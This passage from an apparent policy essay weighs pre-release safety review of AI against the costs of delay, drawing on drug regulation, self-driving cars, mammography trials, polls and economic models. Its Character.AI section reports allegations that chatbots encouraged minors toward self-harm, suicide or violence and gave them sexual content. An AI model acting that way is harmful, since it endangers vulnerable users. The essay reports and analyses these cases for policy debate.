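Changing a technology after people have built their work around it disrupts that work. Foundation models can become embedded quickly because many products depend on the same model, so a flaw found late may affect all of them. Safety requirements are easier to meet before a technology is embedded, so advocates conclude that governments should set them before wide deployment.

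In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of early rules tend to stress how hard change becomes later. But legislators who write rules early have to guess which harms will matter, which is an argument against doing so. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add some after ChatGPT came out the following year. A detailed approval test written in 2021 would probably have tested for the wrong things.

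Rules can also become entrenched. Sexton admits that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, or decades if the rules are too strict, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got years after Europeans and Asians. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it against cheaper alternatives.

The dilemma therefore doesn't determine whether a government should act early or late. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Sexton's proposal would partly follow this advice by putting time limits on decisions to block or release a model and making them reversible where possible. The advice also supports starting with a limited release, because wide deployment makes later changes expensive.

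### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbots or talk to ones that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. No regulator had to approve it. According to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent, two former Google employees launched Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion within little more than a year.

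In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families accused the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence. After the lawsuits, the company added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. Fortune (2026) reports that the company announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. It agreed to settle five of the cases early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October.

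A group of state attorneys general then told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The states counted 2.1 million accounts belonging to American minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). In December 2026 a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that it will keep operating.

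Several of the arguments apply to this case. A death is permanent, parents had no good way to judge the product, and the restriction on minors came only after a very large number of them had used the product. A reviewer in 2021 could have asked what would happen when a lonely 14-year-old used the app for months, and whether the company had any way to keep him off it.

But the case is limited evidence for requiring a safety review before release. The settlements leave the main legal questions about chatbots open (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*), so they don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. A review also might not have prevented them. A standard safety test checks a model's answers to a few thousand prompts, and it might miss a user's attachment to a chatbot that develops over months. An age limit would have been easier to require, but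 children often get around age limits. And since people discuss Character.AI because it went so badly, the case can't show how often early releases end this way.

The bankruptcy isn't good evidence that the market punishes unsafe products either, because a perfectly safe product with the same finances would also have failed. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them. According to Koebler's figures, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), in 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

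Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on liability. The company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. A company that size could never pay for a very large disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it take enough care to prevent one.

### The democratic argument

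Some people argue that governments should require independent checks before release because most of the public wants them. In a democracy, they say, the public should decide how much risk to accept from a new technology. Unlike the other arguments, this one depends on public opinion, which pollsters have surveyed repeatedly, rather than on how well the checks work.

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 poll of US adults that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The AI Policy Institute, which researches AI policy, ran its own survey of 1,007 likely American voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,690 US adults, published in July 2026 as *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. Parker reports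 a poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for the policy it asked about.

| Poll | Result | Did the question mention a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security; 9% would put speed first | Yes, slower development |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025 | 89% agree that AI should not be rolled out until it is proved safe | Yes, it may "slow things down" |
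| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 65% prefer required review before release; 22% prefer voluntary review | No |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 66% prefer mandatory standards; 21% prefer a ban on more powerful AI | No |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 89% support independent review before deployment; 11% oppose it | No |

The margins are too large for any plausible error in the samples to reverse. In Gallup's poll, 72% also wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies themselves to. Mentioning objections doesn't make much difference. When the AI Policy Institute told voters that testing might slow innovation and give the government too much control, between 59% and 71% still supported it, depending on the proposal.

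It is harder to tell how strict people want the checks to be, because their answers depend on the alternative they are offered. Only 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards, but 63% preferred the same ban to no regulation. Wording also matters. In the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That proposal resembles the ban that only 21% chose over standards, so reporting just one of these figures could give a very different impression from reporting the other.

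The polls also don't show what people would give up. "More slowly" doesn't specify what they would lose, and none of these pollsters asked whether people would wait a year for software that might find their own cancer. Many respondents may not have thought much about the subject. Verasight recorded everyone as either a supporter or an opponent of independent review. But when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and offered the option of saying they didn't know enough, 56% chose that option.

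Even a firm majority wouldn't settle the matter, because most people are healthy and can easily wait for medical AI, while the patients who can't wait are a minority. Elected legislators are supposed to weigh such interests, and they can hear evidence that a poll leaves out. The polls are therefore good evidence that a law requiring some independent review would be popular, but legislators can't learn from them what the review should demand or how long it should take.

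### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 besides the famous names. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

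The Statement would lift the prohibition only if scientists agreed that a design was safe and the public accepted it. It also applies earlier than the other proposals, to development as well as release, because its supporters say that nobody knows how to control such a system once it exists.

Alongside the Statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 34% who would allow it once it was shown to be safe and 30% who thought it should never be developed.

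If that 30% didn't change their minds, public support, the second condition, could never exceed 70%, even with perfect evidence of safety. The Statement doesn't say whether 70% would count as "strong", who would measure it, or whether people outside the United States would have a vote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. That describes the first condition fairly, but the second would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

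## What does it cost to wait?

Keeping an AI system off the market until its provider shows it is safe can prevent harm, but people go without its benefits in the meantime. Whoever decides on release can therefore make two errors, releasing a harmful system or withholding a good one. Being stricter makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

Suppose that 100 medical AI systems come up for approval. Unknown to the regulator, 80 would help patients and 20 would harm them.

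| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful systems released** | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Good systems withheld** | 4 of 80 | 24 of 80 |

The strict test keeps out six more harmful systems than the lenient test, but also 20 more good ones. If each harmful system would kill ten people and each good one would save two, the strict test prevents 60 deaths but allows 40 that the good systems would have prevented. If each good system would save four people, the strict test allows 80 such deaths, and the lenient test is better. More evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time to collect, and patients go without the good systems while they wait.

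The victims of the second error are hard to identify. Parents who believed that Character.AI had harmed their children knew whom to sue. If a patient dies of a melanoma that unreleased software would have caught, her death looks like any other melanoma death, and her family has no reason to blame the regulator. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a critique of proposals to approve AI models like drugs, calls these victims an "invisible graveyard". It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for bad drugs but not for delayed ones.

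Companies have the opposite incentive, since they lose sales every week they wait and may never have to pay for harm to outsiders. The victims of a bad release aren't always visible either. An honest benefit claimant may never learn that a fraud score flagged her. The argument about invisible victims therefore applies better to medicines and cars, whose failures tend to make the news, than to software that makes decisions about people out of public view.

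### The drug lag

Until 1962 an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. A law passed that year also required evidence that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what patients lost because of these changes.

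Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman worked out how the number of new drugs had depended on prescription sales and spending on doctors before 1962. If that pattern had continued, companies would have introduced about 41 a year, so he blamed the law for the whole shortfall of about 25. He then compared the value of the missing drugs to patients with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. The losses were much larger than the savings, and the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases, or one to two dollars on a $20 prescription.

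McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal, and economists have argued about drug lag ever since. One reason to doubt the study is that, in Peltzman's own data, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so factors other than the law could cut it by more than half. In his model, market conditions explain that earlier fall, but he had only 15 years of data to fit the model to. However, a comparison with Britain supports him. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies did in 1960–61, and only about half as many in 1966–71.

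The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate. Peltzman inferred it mainly from the market, but the law's supporters thought doctors were prescribing new drugs because they believed exaggerated advertising. He reached the same conclusion when he repeated the calculation with experts' ratings of drugs.

The article's most important limitation when applied to AI is that it didn't examine the law's effects on drug safety. It measured the cost of making companies prove that drugs worked, on top of an existing safety check that had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. The study is therefore a poor argument against a safety review with a deadline, though it is a much better one against adding requirements and removing the deadline.

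Critics of the FDA often prefer individual examples, which they choose knowing that the drug turned out well. Americans got the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. But in 1960 thalidomide also looked like a useful medicine that Americans were waiting for. Peltzman's method is fairer because it counts useless drugs as well as good ones, even if one disputes his totals.

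Delay can also lead people to use something worse. A patient who can't get skin-cancer software because it is still under review may show her mole to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for that use.

### RAND's model of self-driving cars

In 2017 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. Their paper, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, compares two futures.

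| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at that point** | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by** | 2035 | 2040 |
| **Years until they cover 80% of miles driven** | 40 | 30 |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. The researchers also modeled 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

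Most of these lives are lost because a delay also postpones the years when most cars drive themselves and hardly ever crash, along with everything else that comes later. The cars' being 10% safer at the start accounts for very little of the loss. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so cars that were 10% safer and did 1% of the driving would have saved about 37. The total of 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay is 26,000 for each year of delay. A year's delay can therefore lose about as many lives as a year of the mature technology would save, unless people catch up by adopting it faster. RAND assumed that they would partly catch up, with the late cars taking 30 years to spread instead of 40.

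The totals depend on the researchers' assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will buy the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, so its users have to supply those figures. The crucial assumption is that cars learn from driving, so having many on the road makes them safer sooner. In their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves write that waiting might cause few or no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without being in wide use, but they consider this implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company and said that this had no influence on the work.

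Kalra did not want to release the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. She warned that a backlash after one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry, and thought the right moment was "probably somewhere in between". Her warning is about public acceptance more than safety. People tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other drivers, so gaining public acceptance could take much longer than gathering evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

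### What Waymo's crash record adds

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction means about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

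The comparison is careful. It includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault, adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive, and allows for minor injuries that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo chose the methods, but it published them in peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers can check the results against crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. But the record covers limited conditions. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to roads Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would do better than the benchmark.

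Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for us to learn much about deaths, which is what RAND modelled. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths is a little over one for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a precise comparison.

Waymo's record supports RAND's claim that self-driving cars could become much safer than human drivers, and that keeping good ones off the road would therefore lead to more deaths. It does not support the assumption that the cars must be in wide use before they become that safe. Waymo's driverless miles total less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, from Highways News, reports that after only about 22 million miles the cars had 73% fewer injury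 crashes than human drivers. RAND's stricter policies would have required cars to be 75% or 90% safer. RAND counted deaths rather than injury crashes, but a regulator that required a 75% improvement might have delayed Waymo by a few years rather than 20.

That regulator would still have had to let small numbers of the cars onto public roads, because Waymo couldn't have collected this evidence anywhere else. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether each version is safe before releasing it, then checks that judgement against the crash figures. Other companies may not do as well. Cruise, a rival, lost its Californian driving permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

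### Five years of testing in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that work. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

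The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, a difference that just missed statistical significance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

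The full results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could have been due to chance.

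Much of the wait was unavoidable. Having one radiologist read a mammogram instead of two might mean missing dangerous cancers, and a missed cancer can take up to two years to become apparent. The last women joined the study in December 2022, so the answer could not have come before the end of 2024, even with more money.

Suppose a screening programme examines a million women a year and waits for the final results before using AI. If AI really finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, each year of waiting means that doctors find about 1,000 cancers later than they could have. We can't turn that into a number of deaths, because the trial didn't measure deaths, and its figures give us reason to doubt that every extra detection helped. For every 100 cancers that came to light between ordinary screenings, the detection rates imply that radiologists found about 282 at the screening itself. With AI,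 the corresponding figures were 88 and 363. So radiologists found 81 more cancers at screening, but only 12 fewer came to light between screenings. Most of the others would presumably have turned up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, or would never have made the woman ill. Finding the first kind early is a real benefit, but finding the second kind means treating women who didn't need it.

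The years of testing produced good evidence that screening with AI and fewer human readings doesn't miss more of the cancers that matter. A health service with enough radiologists could reasonably wait for that evidence, but one with long queues, where women were missing screening altogether, had a stronger reason to act on the first results.

The trial also didn't amount to a ban, since half of the women in it got the AI and regulators had already cleared the software for sale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists in Germany used AI in the national screening programme during the same period. Using AI this way gets the benefits to patients sooner, but without random assignment, it is harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the AI.

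Another drawback of long trials is that the product changes in the meantime. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on cancers found between screenings. The trial's results probably still apply, but checking this took another study.

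### The case against review before release

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering whether advanced AI models should be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House soon softened this position. An executive order in June set up only a voluntary arrangement, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.

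Several papers objected in detail to Sexton's proposal to let the government refuse a release because of test results, though they don't oppose testing itself. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro wants Congress to give more money to CAISI, the government's testing office, and keep testing voluntary. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also favours voluntary testing, and would give people who defend computer networks early access to new models. In *Certified Uncertain*, written for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, Depp wants developers to test systems throughout their life cycle and courts to hold whoever was at fault liable for harm.

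Their first concern is lost innovation. Castro points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies often develop a new AI model in months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months an AI model is typically in use. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review, and isn't comparable to a 30-day review of an AI model.

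The benefits of earlier release are also easy to overstate. During a review, people can still use the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. The difference may be slight for someone who wants help with a letter, but large for a hospital if only the new model can find the flaws in its computer systems before hackers do. The length of the delay depends on whether developers can train the next model during the review. If they can, a one-month review makes every model a month late. If they have to wait for approval before starting, the delays add up to a year after 12 models.

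Depp also worries that waiting would delay safety lessons, because people learn how to make AI safe partly by using it. Hospitals, banks and farmers will combine a model with their own data and tools in ways no laboratory would think to test, and rival companies discover new safeguards by experimenting. RAND made a similar assumption about cars. The argument is convincing for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but much less so for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the lesson could come from an actual pandemic.

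The second concern is that compliance costs protect established companies, a risk that even the Ada Lovelace Institute concedes. Depp cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A threshold that limited the rules to frontier models would partly address this concern by exempting most small companies. It would not help a small group that releases a powerful model for free, and established companies would still have a say in where the threshold was set. Depp also quotes an opposing view from the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks testing is expensive but necessary to build confidence and encourage people to adopt AI.

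A company that waits may also lose ground to rivals that don't. Castro argues that pre-approval, like restrictions on encryption, would burden mainstream American companies while determined criminals got the same technology elsewhere, in this case from foreign models that anyone can download. How much ground a company loses depends on the length of the review. A company with a three-month lead can spend one month on testing and still be ahead, but a five-year review would erase its lead.

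The final objection is about free speech. Castro regards AI models as information products, more like books than drugs, and American law has long rejected government approval before publication. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that a drug-style review could be unconstitutional. This objection would be strong if reviewers judged a model's political opinions, but it is weaker if they test whether a model can break into a power station's computers, especially if the model can carry out the attack itself as well as explain how.

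Castro also fears that politicians would use approval to punish companies they dislike, and mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. That danger is real, but the government suspended access to Fable 5 without an approval law. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal might make such decisions less political than they are now.

Opponents of review also face the risk that a disaster will lead to stricter rules. Peltzman doubted that the 1962 drug law would have passed without the thalidomide scandal, even though the existing rules had kept the drug off the American market. If he was right about the law's harms, Americans lost useful medicines for years partly because of an accident that happened mostly in Europe. An AI company that wants light regulation therefore has a selfish reason to want its competitors' products tested as well as its own.

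### Does the long-run future favour speed?

The largest estimates of the losses from delay come from philosophy. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered a future in which humanity settles other star systems. Each year of delay would mean an enormous number of lives never lived, which looks like an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay would lose only a small fraction of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1% of its future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about the same. On this view, any realistic delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. The argument applies only to technology that could end humanity, so it doesn't help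 decide how long to test hiring software.

More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would be best for people who are already alive, and his answer was far more impatient. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them 1,400. If the risk that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy when

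(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Almost all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, the first year of waiting reduces it by five percentage points, which outweighs those deaths. His formula then gives an ideal delay of about nine years. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year reduces it by only half a point, so the ideal delay is zero.

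In a more detailed version of the analysis, the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it, when researchers can test the system itself and safety is likely to progress fastest. In many cases the ideal pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

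Bostrom's two papers are compatible because the first counts everyone who might ever live, while the second deliberately leaves out future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the second as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection has force even if only living people count, since many of them want their grandchildren and humanity to survive and would not trade that for a good chance of a very long life. People would also disagree about whether to take the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that someone old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than someone young and healthy, but whoever launches the AI would be taking the risk for both.

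## When is it better to release now, test first or run a pilot?

Suppose a health service can give all its patients an AI system that advises them on symptoms now, or spend a year testing it first. Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful, and *L* the loss if the service releases a harmful system to everyone. The test catches a harmful system with probability *d*, and a good system brings a benefit of *b* per year.

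Testing prevents the loss only if the system is harmful and the test catches it, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It costs a year's benefit only if the system is good, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *b*. The service should test first when

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Say there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, and the test catches 80% of harmful systems. A good system is worth €10 million a year for ten years, and a harmful one does €200 million of damage. In millions of euros, the two choices are worth:

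- Release now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40
- Test first: 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 64

Testing first is worth much more. But if the service could notice the harm within weeks and switch the system off, the damage might be only €20 million. Releasing now would then be worth €76 million and testing first about €71 million. The two choices are worth the same when the damage is €50 million.

With €200 million at stake, a test is worth doing if it catches more than a fifth of harmful systems. Tests of general-purpose AI may catch far fewer than 80%, but they could still meet that threshold. Wrongly rejecting good systems is a bigger problem. The rule assumes that every good system passes. If 30% of them failed and never reached patients, testing would be worth only €42 million.

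### What a pilot adds

The service could also give the system to 5% of patients for the first year, and to everyone afterwards if nothing goes wrong. During the pilot, a good system earns €0.5 million and a harmful one does €10 million of damage. If the pilot fails to reveal the problem, the harmful system does another €190 million of damage.

| Value in € millions | Damage of 200 | Damage of 20 |
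|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 40 | 76 |
| **Test for a year** | 64 | 71.2 |
| **Pilot that catches 80% of harmful systems** | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| **Pilot that catches 95%** | 68.5 | 72.0 |

When the possible damage is large, a pilot that is no better than the laboratory test at detecting harmful systems is a slightly worse choice, because it puts patients at risk without giving the service any more information. A pilot becomes the best choice if it detects more than about 83% of harmful systems, which is plausible if real patients use the system in ways the testers didn't think of.

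*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, likewise treats the benefit of a pilot as learning rather than current income. In the model, the firm wants to learn how good next year's AI will be, so it may hold back even if today's product is perfectly safe. On either view, a pilot that nobody evaluates provides no more than a small rollout would.

These calculations assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a pilot with 5% of the patients would cause 5% of the damage. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help someone make a virus, because one user in a small pilot could cause all the damage. If a harmful system did the full €200 million of damage during the pilot, the pilot would be worth €32 million, less than releasing the system to everyone at once.

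### The value of keeping a choice open

If the service waited a year and then released the system without testing it, its choice would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32, which is less than releasing now. Waiting is valuable only because the service can learn something during the year and change its decision, which raises the value from 32 to 64. Economists call the difference option value.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described the value of keeping a choice open. They were concerned with development that permanently destroys a natural area. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam next year, but it can't undo a dam after learning that the valley mattered more than it thought. Even a government that doesn't mind risk should therefore require more than a small expected gain before it builds.

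The same reasoning supports waiting to release an AI system only when release is hard to reverse and better information is expected. If the service can switch the system off within weeks, it keeps most of its options after release, and the option value of waiting falls from 32 to about 3.

### Do people learn by waiting or by using?

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that this information arrives as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched by then can't switch back.

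In their numerical example, the chance of such a disaster is 20%. If one is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors where the damage would be smallest should adopt the technology first, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

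More surprisingly, adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology improves faster. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. This holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces, but where damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

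The 40 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the new technology starts at the same quality as the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and in their formula no sector switches for about the first 18 years. That assumption doesn't fit a hospital whose software already finds more cancers. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They argue that many misuses become apparent before use is widespread, but concede that early use might also teach people something.

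In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI, and discover it sooner the more they use it. The model has two periods, and the planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each.

A tool might bring a benefit of 10 a year but have a 50% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 21 a year. On average it loses 0.5 a year, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn from using it. But if everyone uses it for a year, finds out whether it is harmful and can then drop it if it is, the second year is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and the two years together are worth 4.5. Society should therefore accept the small expected loss in the first year to find out whether the tool is harmful.

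If nobody can stop using the tool once they have started, adopting it everywhere has an expected loss of 1 over the two years, but partial adoption is still worthwhile. By Gans's formula, about 45% of people should use it in the first year, and everyone else should join if no harm appears. This is a much larger pilot than most regulators would accept, but in this model a small pilot has only a small chance of revealing the harm.

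Gans compares how the chance to learn changes early adoption under each assumption:

| | People can stop using the AI | They cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| **They learn only from use** | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if it looked worthwhile anyway; perhaps faster if it looked like a bad bet |
| **They learn with time, without using it** | No change | Adopt more slowly if it looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

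Neither assumption fits every kind of harm. A laboratory can test whether skin-cancer software works on dark skin if it has suitable photographs, but it would struggle to find out how talking to a chatbot every night for a year affects teenagers. Gans gives the example of education, where AI may discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn, so a useful tool could fail a short trial.

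In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology and enough time has passed, so neither a long laboratory study nor a quick mass release would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

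The cap works even if the company knows more than the regulator. It stops a company that wants to go too fast. A company goes slower than the cap only if it sees a chance of bad news, and since it cares less about the harm than society does, society should welcome its caution. This result requires that companies are always keener on the technology than society is, and that the regulator can work out a sensible pace from its own information, which is hard to do.

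### How much risk of extinction is worth taking?

*L* is hard to estimate when the possible loss is human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates it from what people will pay for an extra year of life. In the United States that is about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). A year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, so society should start running the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra money does less for them, so this ratio rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

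When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, which is another common assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold is five instead of ten, and society shouldn't start at all under either assumption.

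Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the risk is taken once, at the start. If wellbeing has an upper limit, the highest acceptable risk is about 5% when AI only speeds up growth, but 29% when it also halves the death rate. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery also relies on longer lives making more risk acceptable.

Jones chose the yearly risks for illustration, and in these models nobody learns anything or makes the AI safer by waiting. He points out that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then do the calculation. His model is therefore more useful for deciding what final level of risk to accept than for deciding whether to test.

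### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

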